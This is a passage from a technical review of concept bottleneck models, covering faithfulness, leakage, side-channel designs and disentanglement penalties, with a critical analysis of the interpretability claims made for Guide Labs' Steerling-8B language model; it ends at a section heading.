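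Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a projection faithful if its settings θ minimise

E[L(π_θ(f(x)), c)]

where f(x) is the frozen network's internal state for image x, π_θ is the projection, c holds the true concept labels, L measures the error, and E is the average over images from the actual task. In other words, no other settings would bring the scores closer to the truth on the images that matter. The definition covers only the meaning of the scores and leaves aside how the classifier uses them. It is also relative, since the best available projection counts as faithful even if the frozen network holds too little information to recognise a concept well.

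Good task accuracy does not establish this kind of faithfulness. The researchers filled projections with random numbers, so that each "concept" was an arbitrary direction in the network's state. As they added more random directions, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, approached that of the original network. Models with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than models of the same size with random concepts.

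Enough random scores let a classifier work out the original state. Suppose a state depends on two numbers, a and b, and two meaningless scores equal 2a + b and a − b. If the scores are 7 and 2, then a must be 3 and b must be 1. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if states vary in only m independent directions, at least m random scores are almost certainly enough to recover the state exactly. The classifier can then do whatever the original network did. In real networks, states may only approximately be limited to m directions.

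The researchers therefore examined the projections directly, using artificial images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. The task was to identify which of 36 possible objects each image showed. They measured how closely each concept's direction matched the one learned from true labels (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle) and how often the concept predictions were right. They also replaced the learned classifier with the correct rule for deriving the answer from the true concepts, which should work if the concept scores represent the concepts they are named after.

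| Source of the concept labels | Match in direction | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, learned classifier | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Similar images, all objects share the concept | 0.97 | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Similar images, at least one object has the concept | 0.57 | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |
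| Task images, true labels with 25% random noise | 0.02 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images labelled by CLIP | 0.05 | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images labelled by DINOv3 | 0.05 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images labelled by Grounding DINO | 0.02 | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifiers were almost perfect in every row, so their accuracy showed none of the differences. With the correct rule, accuracy fell to 21% for concepts learned from visually different images and to 4% for those labelled by Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects from text descriptions. Guessing would have given about 3%.

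The direct measures also sometimes disagree. Noisy true labels gave a direction match of only 0.02, yet the concepts were 98% accurate and worked well with the correct rule. With Grounding DINO's labels, the concepts were 85% accurate but almost useless. This is probably because any given shape or colour is absent from most images, so a projection that nearly always predicts "absent" can still be right most of the time.

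Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. One is a difference between the images used to teach a concept and those used in the task. To estimate this difference, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and calculate 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The result is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. Its correlation with the projections' loss of accuracy was above 0.9 on the artificial images and above 0.85 on bird photographs. It is the most practical of the paper's measures because developers can calculate it without concept labels for the task.

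The other cause is consistent labelling errors. Random errors tend to cancel out in training, which is why 25% noise did so little damage. But if a labeller marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the projection learns to detect water. The researchers measure this by correlating the labelling errors with the network's internal state. Grounding DINO had the lowest, and therefore best, average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), yet its concepts did worst with the correct rule. The correlation may help diagnose a labeller, but it is a poor basis for choosing one. Grounding DINO was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on natural photographs, while these images show geometric shapes on a white background.

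Wrong names and leakage can occur separately. In the table's first row, the projection recognised every concept correctly, but a separate test showed that the learned classifier still used leaked information. Conversely, the correct rule uses only the concepts' intended meanings, so it cannot exploit leakage, but it gives wrong answers when the concept predictions are wrong.

### The case for leakage

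Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it, because if the concept list is incomplete, an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere. In this account, leakage is "benign" if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept sits in a part of the representation that an intervention can change without destroying the rest. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers the model gives after every concept is set to its true value.

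The main test used bird photographs with 22 concepts to compare a model that had 500 additional unnamed variables and the new penalty with an independently trained bottleneck that had little leakage. The larger model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the bottleneck, and predicted the concepts about as well. It also became more accurate when researchers corrected its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five variables with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.01.

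These results are strong evidence that the larger model is accurate and responds well to corrections, but weaker evidence that its explanations are true. Five large weights can matter less than 500 small ones, and the overlap in the top five would not reveal this. For example, if five concepts have weights of 1, 500 other variables have weights of 0.05, and every variable is at its maximum of 1, the concepts contribute 5 to the logit and the other variables contribute 25.

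Better answers after corrections are not conclusive either. Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept with one vector for "present" and another for "absent". On two of five datasets, the vector for the correct state carried more information about the answer than the vector for the wrong state. A correction could therefore improve the answer partly by giving the second stage a more informative vector. The 500-variable model does not have this problem, because each correction replaces a single number.

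Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. This conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining how a model gets from concepts to its answer. A strict bottleneck with 22 concepts cannot fully explain the first, but its answer depends only on those 22 values. Even when it misidentifies a bird, the values and the second stage's rule fully account for how it got from concepts to answer. Leakage improves the answer but makes that account incomplete.

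The defence is more convincing when the extra information is kept separate from the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's use of "leakage" covers side channels, including the 500 unnamed variables. An explanation can list these variables' contribution separately and remain true. It cannot do so for the knee model, where one number represents both the spur and the cartilage damage. The new penalty could not fully repair such a model, because correcting the score erases the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga found this pattern on the animal task with nine concepts, where jointly trained models that did not keep the extra information separate beat the strict bottleneck at first but lost accuracy as researchers corrected their concepts.

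Leakage can also help developers find concepts missing from their list. When continuous scores predict the answer better than yes-or-no labels do, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating this as a warning and asking experts to refine the concepts. A radiologist who compared knees that scored 0.91 with knees that scored 0.97 might notice the cartilage damage and add it to the list.

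## Separate channels for information without a name

Many designers give the extra information a path of its own, so that the concept scores do not have to carry it. Debot and Marra show that a wide range of these side-channel models share one form. One function estimates the named concepts C from the input x, another computes the side channel's content Z from the same input, and a third computes the answer y from both:

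p(y | x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over every combination of concept values c and side-channel values z, and weights each combination by its probability for this input. Suppose a model has one yes-or-no concept, "bone spur", and one yes-or-no side-channel variable. For one knee, it gives the spur a probability of 0.9 and the other variable a probability of 0.5. It recommends surgery with probability 1 if both are present, 0.6 if only the spur is, 0.4 if only the other variable is, and 0 if neither is. The total is 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.74. Many models assign each variable a single value instead of a probability, so the sum has only one term.

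### Four ways to fill the side channel

Designs differ mainly in what they use for Z, which determines how much a reader can learn from the explanation.

| Design | Content of Z | What a reader can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid post-hoc model | One correction to each answer's score | The concepts' score and the correction, which add up to the total | Why the correction has that size |
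| Concept residual model | A vector of unlabelled values | The concept values, and what happens when someone replaces the vector | What the vector holds and how the model combines it with the concepts |
| Concept embedding model | Two vectors per concept | The probability that each concept is present | What else each concept's vectors carry |
| Additional unsupervised concepts | Unlabelled variables, plus a weight for every variable | Each variable's value, weight and contribution | What the unlabelled variables mean, and why the weights differ between inputs |

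Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) introduced the hybrid post-hoc model in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They first trained a classifier on the concepts alone and froze it. They then trained a correction, computed from the original network's internal state, to make up for the classifier's errors. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, the concepts alone gave 52.0% accuracy and the correction raised this to 68.0%, close to the original network's 70.1%. Removing the correction shows what the model would have predicted from the concepts alone.

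The correction can also undo changes to the concept part. In one test, every training photo of a table also showed a dog, so the researchers removed the "dog" concept's weight for the answer "table" and rescaled the remaining weights. Across ten such cases, this raised accuracy on photos without the misleading object by 9.3 percentage points in the concept-only models but only 5.8 points in the hybrids, probably because the correction still carried information about that object. The difference nearly disappeared when 30 volunteers in a separate study chose which concepts to remove (9.9 points against 9.4).

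Correcting a concept in a hybrid changes only the concepts' part of the score, so the correction term doesn't alter the effect of correcting a concept. This fits the results in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), where adding such a term improved accuracy slightly but didn't significantly change how quickly accuracy rose as researchers corrected concepts.

A concept residual model passes a whole vector to the answer, usually through a neural network that also receives the concepts. This vector may not pick up what the concept list lacks. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by adding a spare variable to a model that lacked one of three concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the variable scored an average of 0.4 at identifying the missing concept, with a spread of 0.4 between training runs. It sometimes carried information about the two named concepts instead.

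Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, found a further problem with unlabelled variables. In models that had them, correcting the named concepts did little for accuracy on either bird photographs or celebrity faces. Their alternative computes two vectors from each input for every concept, one for "present" (ĉ⁺) and one for "absent" (ĉ⁻), and mixes them according to the concept's estimated probability p̂:

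ĉ = p̂ · ĉ⁺ + (1 − p̂) · ĉ⁻

If p̂ is 0.1 and the vectors are (4, 1) and (0, 3), the mixture is (0.4, 2.8). A user who knows that the concept is present can set p̂ to 1, which changes the mixture to (4, 1). Training included such corrections at random, each with a probability of 25%, so that the model learned to respond to them.

Debot and Marra count the vectors in this design as a side channel. This is more accurate than the view of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who argue that all the information flows through the concepts, because the concept labels supervise the vectors. The labels train the probability, but nothing stops the vectors from carrying other information. In the original experiments, the vectors for "has white wings" also grouped birds by species. A reader who sees "white wings, 98%" cannot tell that the same vector helped to identify the species more directly.

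Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, represented each variable with a single number. Adding 144 unlabelled variables to the 112 bird concepts lowered the error rate from 19.9% to 17.7%, and adding only 16 lowered it to 18.3%. The model multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results, so a reader can see every contribution. However, a neural network computes new weights for each image, so "black wings" could count towards a species in one photo and against it in another. A training penalty discourages abrupt changes in the weights, but the reader still cannot see why the weights have the values they do. Debot and Marra therefore treat the weights, including those on named concepts, as part of the side channel.

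When Sawada and Nakamura replaced some named concepts with the same number of unlabelled variables, accuracy hardly changed, but the new variables did not reproduce the concepts they replaced. In a similar model for driving scenes, a map of the image regions that influenced one unlabelled variable highlighted a traffic sign, the signals and the cars ahead, a combination that has no ordinary name.

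### When the list is complete but the rule is too simple

A model can rely heavily on a side channel even when its concept list is complete, although such reliance suggests that something is missing. Debot and Marra give an example based on "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Many stairway lights with one switch upstairs and one downstairs work this way. Suppose a model predicts from a photo of the two switches whether the light is on. Its concepts are c₁, "upstairs switch up", and c₂, "downstairs switch up". The light is on when exactly one switch is up, so the two concepts fully determine the answer.

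A weighted sum of the concepts still cannot compute whether the light is on. Let the logit be w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b, where a logit above zero means "on". The light is off when both switches are down or both are up, so b and w₁ + w₂ + b must each be at most zero. Adding them gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. The light is on when only one switch is up, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must each be above zero. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. No weights and b can satisfy both conditions.

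A side channel solves the problem by supplying two combinations of the concepts, z₁ for "only upstairs up" and z₂ for "only downstairs up". The logit can then be z₁ + z₂ − 0.5.

| c₁ | c₂ | z₁ | z₂ | Logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | on |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | off |

This model gives the named concepts no weight, so its explanation attributes every "on" to unnamed factors. Another model could produce the same answers using a single side-channel variable z for "both up", with the logit c₁ + c₂ − 2z − 0.5, and its explanation would attribute part of the result to the switches. The share attributed to named concepts can therefore depend on which solution training finds, even when the task, concepts and answers are identical.

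Developers can check whether the concept list is complete by training a flexible classifier on the true concept labels alone. If it predicts correctly, the list is complete and the model needs a better rule, or a named combination such as "switches in different positions". If it fails despite plenty of training data, the list is probably missing a concept.

### Keeping the side channel from repeating the concepts

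A side channel can also hold a second copy of a concept. If a doctor corrects the named value for "bone spur", the copy doesn't change, and the model may keep using it. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compared three ways to prevent this. The first adds a training penalty for covariance between the concepts and the side channel, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The second, whitening, transforms all the values so that they are uncorrelated. The third penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the concepts and the side channel, I(C; Z), which is zero only if the two are independent, not just uncorrelated.

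To keep leakage out of the comparison, the researchers trained the part of the model that computes the answer on true concept labels. They then tested each model in three ways, giving it the true concepts, the concepts from another image, or a random side channel. These are the accuracies on the bird photographs:

| Model | No change | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side channel |
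|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | n/a |
| Side channel, no separation | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

Without any separation, the model identified 75% of the birds even when given another bird's concepts, so it could rely almost entirely on its side channel. Correcting the concepts would not have exposed this, because the true concepts still raised its accuracy to 93%. Whitening and the mutual-information penalty also look equally good when the concepts are corrected, but very different when they are wrong. A developer who wants to know whether a model depends on its concepts should therefore test it with wrong concept values as well as correct ones.

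*Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) applies a similar idea to concept embedding models. It moves information unrelated to the concepts into a separate vector, using a penalty on statistical dependence and adversarial training, in which parts of a network are trained against each other. A decoder must rebuild the network's internal state from the concept vectors and the separate vector together, so that the separation does not discard useful information.

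Making the side channel Z independent of the named concepts does not limit how much the answer relies on it. Suppose only cartilage damage determines whether a knee needs surgery, and the damage is unrelated to bone spurs. A side channel that detects the damage is completely independent of the "bone spur" concept, yet it decides every answer. Conversely, a side channel could copy the concept exactly and do no harm if the model gave it no weight. Debot and Marra conclude that independence is neither sufficient nor necessary for an answer to depend on named concepts. They propose measuring reliance directly with a Sidechannel Independence Score, which compares a model's answers with and without the side channel's information.

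In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Zabounidis and colleagues, the concepts were 20 broad groups of five classes each, so a model that knew only the right group could get 20% of the answers right. With the mutual-information penalty, the model's accuracy was 60% normally and 83% when it was given the true group. Accuracy fell to 8% with another image's group and to 11% with a random side channel. The penalty made the model depend on its concepts, but the model still needed the side channel to choose among the five classes in a group.

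Separation can also lower accuracy. In the stairway example, z₁ and z₂ are useful because they depend on the switches, so a strict independence requirement would rule them out. For any fixed value of an independent Z, a weighted sum gets at most three of the four switch positions right, so accuracy cannot exceed 75% if all four are equally common. When Zabounidis and colleagues used the original, noisier concept labels for each bird photo, the mutual-information penalty lowered accuracy from 76% to 73%, apparently because it made the model use concepts it otherwise would not have used.

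### Corrections that reach the side channel

Marcou and colleagues instead want the unnamed variables to supply information the concepts lack but stay related to them, so that correcting a concept can also update the unnamed variables. If a user confirms that an animal has flippers, an unnamed variable that tends to accompany flippers should probably change too.

Their Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model has 20 unnamed variables in its main version. For each image, it predicts an average for each variable's logit and a covariance for each pair of logits, which together define a joint normal distribution over all the logits, named and unnamed. The model draws samples from this distribution, turns each into yes-or-no values, and computes the answer from a weighted sum of those values. Concepts and unnamed variables can vary together for the same image, so Debot and Marra's formula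 fits the model exactly only if a joint probability p(c, z | x) replaces the product p(c | x) · p(z | x).

When a user corrects a concept, the model first gives it a typical logit for "present" or "absent", much as Koh and colleagues did in most of their bird models. It then updates the averages of the unnamed logits with the standard formula for a normal distribution:

new μ_r = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

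μ_r and μ_c are the predicted averages for the unnamed and named logits, z_c holds the corrected concept logits, Σ_rc holds the covariances between unnamed and named logits, and Σ_cc holds the covariances among the named ones. Suppose "flippers" has an average logit of −1 and a variance of 1, and an unnamed variable has an average logit of 0.2 and a covariance of 0.5 with "flippers". If a correction sets the "flippers" logit to 2, which is 3 above its average, the unnamed variable's average logit rises by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, to 1.7. The unnamed variable's probability, computed at its average logit, rises from 0.55 to 0.85.

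To keep the model responsive to corrections, Marcou and colleagues adapt Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, which penalizes the model for answering wrongly after it has been corrected. In their version, the corrections also update the unnamed variables before the model answers.

They tested the model on the full and shortened lists of bird and animal concepts. The nine remaining animal concepts were black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. The accuracies before any corrections, averaged over three training runs, were:

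| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck, no unnamed variables | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model, no correction penalty | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
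| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The unnamed variables made little difference with full lists, but with short lists they added 19 percentage points on birds and 23 on animals over the otherwise similar stochastic bottleneck. Some of the gain may come from the problem in the stairway example, since all the concept-based models use a weighted sum for the final step. The concept embedding model did just as well on the animals.

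The new model's advantage is clearer when users correct its concepts. With 22 bird concepts, it beat the concept embedding model when researchers corrected only a few. When they corrected all 22, its accuracy exceeded 90%. A linear classifier given only the true concepts reached 84.9%, so the unnamed variables were still contributing. The training penalty mattered most when there were many unnamed variables. With 500 of them, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy unless the penalty was used, in which case the model responded to corrections about as well as it did with 20 unnamed variables.

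It is less clear how much of this comes from updating the unnamed variables, because the experiments vary the penalty and the number of variables but never switch off only the update. Marcou and colleagues also point out that concepts and unnamed variables may vary together across images but have little covariance for any single image. Correcting a concept would then barely change the unnamed variables. With 22 concepts, going from 20 to 500 unnamed variables increases the number of distinct entries in the covariance table from 903 to 136,503.

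The update also complicates explanations. Suppose correcting "flippers" from absent to present adds 0.8 to the logit through the concept's own weight and switches on an unnamed variable that adds another 1.1. The logit rises by 1.9, so an explanation based on the concept's weight alone would miss more than half of the increase. A faithful explanation of a correction has to include the correction's effects on the side channel.

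### Replacing unnamed factors with words

In *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) try to end up with no unnamed factors. Their model scores an image's CLIP representation against the representations of concept words, then adds a few unnamed directions to make up for missing concepts. Each training step first adjusts only the weights on the named concepts, then freezes them and trains the unnamed directions. This order encourages the model to rely on the named concepts as much as it can.

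The method then replaces the unlabelled directions one at a time until none remain. Each new direction is trained to improve accuracy while staying close to words from a large bank of nouns and adjectives. The closeness penalty is 1 minus the direction's average similarity to the five nearest words.

On CIFAR-100, a model using 372 original concepts and 15 discovered ones reached 67.9% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for a linear classifier using the whole CLIP representation. Across six tasks with labelled attributes, adding discovered concepts raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 70.1%, while the linear classifier reached 77.1%. The gain was smallest on birds, from 59.9% to 62.4%. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable word bank is hard to build for tasks with such fine distinctions.

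The process is closer to replacing the unclear vectors than to translating them into concepts, which is how the paper describes it. Each new direction starts from the average of the existing named concepts plus random noise, not from the unlabelled direction it replaces, so the word it ends up near does not tell us what the old factor meant. The new name also needs checking. One discovered concept, "nectar", helped the model tell honeybees from dragonflies, and the paper's explanation is that honeybees gather nectar from flowers. But nectar is rarely visible in a photograph, so the variable may be responding to the flowers.

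## Steerling-8B: a language model built from named and unnamed concepts

Shang and colleagues tried to replace every unnamed factor with a word, but Guide Labs kept the unnamed factors in Steerling-8B, the language model it released in February 2026. The model has 33,732 named concepts, three times as many unnamed ones (101,196) and a leftover term. Most earlier concept bottleneck models sorted images into classes, so a few dozen or a few hundred concepts covered much of what they needed. A model that writes about any subject needs a much longer list.

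### Building the list

Guide Labs made the list of names, called Atlas, before training the model. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had an existing language model tag each passage with words or phrases such as "anime" or "fishing techniques". This gave about 14 million different tags. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, and the team discarded about 17,000 that a language model rated as incoherent. The language model then named the remaining groups, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 topics. Fixed lists of tones, demographic references and safety-related categories brought the total to 33,732.

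Guide Labs then trained a smaller model to label all 11 billion passages of Steerling-8B's training text. Each label applies to a whole passage and doesn't indicate which words express the concept. The labels are also fairly loose. A language model rated the connection between labels and held-out passages at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 is weak and 3 is moderate.

### From concepts to words

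Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to fill in blanks by hiding some of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text and having the model restore them. To generate text, the model fills in blocks of 64 blanks over several steps. For each position, the network's 32 layers produce an internal state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. The concept module sits between these layers and the output layer, which computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

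The module computes a value between 0 and 1 for each concept, named or unnamed. Each concept also has a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learns in training. Multiplying every named concept's direction by its value and adding the results gives k, and the same calculation for the unnamed concepts gives u. The leftover term comes last, by subtraction:

ε = h − k − u, and therefore h = k + u + ε

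The logit for a token y is therefore the sum of the three terms given earlier, k · W_y, u · W_y and ε · W_y, where W_y is the output layer's weight vector for y.

A named concept with value a and direction K contributes a × (K · W_y) to the logit. If a is 0.5 and K · W_y is 3, the concept adds 1.5. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones at each position, so an explanation of one token has at most 160 contributions plus the leftover. In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address".

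Steerling-8B's 101,196 unnamed concepts are separate variables, but they overlap and may not all represent separate ideas. To save memory, Guide Labs builds all their directions from a shared set of 256, so almost any one direction equals a weighted sum of 256 others.

### What the training rewards

Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties, or losses:

- The language-modelling loss is high when the model gives the hidden tokens a low probability.
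- The concept loss is high when the values of the named concepts disagree with the Atlas labels. Since a label covers a whole passage, the concept only has to be active somewhere in it. If its values at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the model's probability that it appears at all is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.93.
- The reconstruction loss is high when u is far from what remains of h after subtracting the correct named concepts. Lowering this loss tends to shrink the leftover term.
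- The independence loss is high when k and u rise and fall together, which discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating the named ones. As with other side channels, it does not limit how much the output relies on them.

During training, Guide Labs also randomly drop the leftover term from the sum, at a rate of 10% in the main stage and 30% in a shorter final stage, to keep the model from relying on it too heavily. They also sometimes replace the model's values for the named concepts with the correct ones from the labels, a technique called teacher forcing.

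### Why the sum is always exact

As Guide Labs stress, splitting the logit in this way involves no approximation. But this would be true even if the concepts were nonsense, because ε makes up whatever k and u miss. Suppose a state has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the output layer's weights for "yes" are (0.5, 0.5), which gives a logit of 2.0. The middle column below repeats the contributions from case A, the first of the invented classifier's two inputs. The right-hand column replaces k with an arbitrary vector.

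| | Case A | Case A with a meaningless k |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, k | (2, 0.4), contributes +1.2 | (−5, 7), contributes +1.0 |
| Unnamed factor, u | (1, 1.2), contributes +1.1 | (1, 1.2), contributes +1.1 |
| Leftover term, ε | (0, −0.6), contributes −0.3 | (7, −7.2), contributes −0.1 |
| Sum | (3, 1), logit 2.0 | (3, 1), logit 2.0 |

Both columns add up exactly, so an exact sum is no evidence that the names are right or that the concepts affect the output. The output layer receives h in both columns, as it would if someone deleted the concept module and passed the state straight through. Guide Labs notes in its appendix that the recombined state is identical to h when it includes the leftover term. A diagram of the model in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows the same two steps, removing the concept information from the state and then adding it back.

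The module affects the output only when something changes the sum. In training, dropping ε or correcting the named concepts gives the output layer a state other than h, so the language-modelling loss favours concepts that help predict the text. After training, a user can change the sum by editing a concept. If a concept contributes +0.5 to a logit, deleting it while keeping ε fixed lowers the logit by exactly 0.5. This perfect agreement depends on keeping ε fixed, because if the program recalculated ε after the edit, the new ε would make up the difference and the logit would not change.

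In an earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), the concept module sent only k + u to the output layer, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. The leftover term in the released model lets information bypass them.

Even with perfect concepts, the sum would explain only the last step of the calculation, not how 32 layers produced h or why "Risk and Danger" was active. The answer may already be determined before that step, as in the model with one decisive neuron. The sum also explains one logit at a time, but the choice of token depends on how the logits compare. A concept that adds 1 to the logits of both "buy" and "sell" contributes to whichever token is chosen but does not affect the choice between them.

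### What the contribution figure counts

Guide Labs measure how much of the output comes from the concept module with a figure they call concept contribution:

concept contribution = (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

They average this over predictions on text held out from training. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reported over 84%. The later technical report gives 85.1% after the main training stage and 87.6% for the finished model.

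This is coverage with the unnamed factors included. In case A, it equals (1.2 + 1.1) / (1.2 + 1.1 + 0.3) = 2.3/2.6 = 0.88, almost the same as Steerling-8B's average of 0.876. The named concepts alone account for 1.2/2.6 = 0.46. Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives separate figures for named and unnamed concepts, so in Steerling-8B the named concepts could account for 0.8 of the 0.876 or almost none of it.

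Concept contribution can also rise without any improvement in the named concepts. In an experiment with smaller models, Guide Labs let the unnamed concepts have independent directions instead of building them from the shared 256. Concept contribution rose from about 0.80 to about 0.90, while the match between the named concepts and their names stayed the same.

The figure also does not measure meaning. The meaningless k in the table above scores 2.1/2.2 = 0.95, which is better than case A. This example favours the meaningless k, though, because large arbitrary values in k normally need equally large values in ε to cancel them, which would lower the average over many predictions.

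The announcement argues that a high figure matters for control, because otherwise users would be adjusting a side channel while the model's output depended mostly on something else. But the unnamed concepts are also a side channel, and their contribution raises the figure.

### Removing the leftover term

Guide Labs tested the leftover term in two ways. First, it trained models of about 1.5 billion weights with and without the term. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of which sentence best continues a text, the model without the term levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the model with it. Guessing would give 0.25, so removing the term cut the margin over chance by nearly half. The model without the term had a concept contribution of 1.0, but only because it had no leftover to count. Guide Labs judged the loss of ability too large and kept the term.

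The release announcement reports the other test, in which the team removed ε from the finished Steerling-8B. Scores on several standard benchmarks changed only slightly. This is better evidence than the exact sum, because without ε the output layer receives only k + u instead of h. The named and unnamed concepts together must therefore carry most of what those benchmarks require. Testing the named concepts alone would require removing u as well, and the announcement includes no such test.

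The two results are compatible because they address different questions. A small model may need the leftover term to learn well, perhaps because its concept values are unreliable early in training, while a large model that has had some training without the term can still work when it is removed.

### Do the names fit?

Guide Labs tested Atlas's automatic names with people. For each of 100 concepts, it listed words that appear unusually often in the passages labelled with that concept. A word's score is its frequency in those passages divided by its frequency in all passages. For example, a word that makes up 0.2% of the labelled passages and 0.01% of the whole collection scores 20.

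In the first phase, nine people saw only the word lists. They named each list and rated how clearly its words formed a recognisable concept, from 1 (least clear) to 5 (clearest). The average rating was 3.52, with 55% of ratings at 4 or 5, 27% at 3, and 17% at 1 or 2.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

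| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred Atlas's name to a person's with a probability of 0.62 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.66). The language model that wrote Atlas's names was given 50 to 100 of the tags behind each concept, while the people were given only the word list. But the raters judged every name against the same list, which should have helped the people's names.

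The study suggests that Atlas's method usually produces sensible names, but it covered only 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the list. Guide Labs acknowledge that the results do not validate each concept, that some concepts need expertise the raters may have lacked, and that a word list is weaker evidence than the original documents. More importantly, the study did not test Steerling-8B. The raters judged whether a name suits a set of passages, so the results do not show whether the model's variable with that name tracks the same thing.

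Two other measures do involve the model's variables, though neither rules out leakage. According to the release announcement, the named concepts detect their labels in new text with an AUC of 96.2%. Roughly, this means that given one passage with the label and one without, the concept is more active in the passage with the label 96% of the time. To measure name alignment, Guide Labs list the tokens whose logits a concept's direction raises most, and a language model rates how well they match the concept's name on a scale from 1 to 5. Steerling-8B averages 3.77.

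Name alignment shows most clearly that nothing about the names can be inferred from an exact sum. Guide Labs trained two small models that differed only in their teacher forcing. One kept receiving the correct named values half the time, and its alignment rose to about 3.7. The other gradually stopped receiving them, and its alignment stalled near 2.6. The two models predicted text equally well, and the sum was exact in both.

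Guide Labs say that training never directly rewards alignment. This is true of the main stage, but in the final stage they trained the model to respond to an injected concept by making the tokens typical of that concept's passages more likely, which is close to what alignment measures. The alignment score barely changed, from 3.73 to 3.77, so this training probably made little difference.

### Reading the unnamed concepts

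Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) applies the same token lists to the unnamed concepts. One concept makes British spellings more likely, and another does the same for the word "you" in six languages. Others respond to typing errors or distinguish spelled-out numbers from digits.

The team scored each concept's coherence by combining three measures computed from the model's own numbers. Scores centred on 0.35 to 0.45 for named concepts and 0.20 to 0.30 for unnamed ones, with considerable overlap. A language model also rated each concept from 0 to 10, based on its top tokens and assigned label. Both kinds scored mostly 7 to 8 for crispness and 5 to 7 for usefulness.

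The language model's ratings deserve less weight than the coherence scores, because fluent labels may have influenced them and Guide Labs reports no human study of the unnamed concepts. Top tokens show what a concept promotes, not what activates it, so a label based on them is a hypothesis that still needs testing. For example, a concept that makes British spellings more likely could be activated by earlier British spellings, a British subject, or the layout of a particular newspaper's website.

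### Changing a concept

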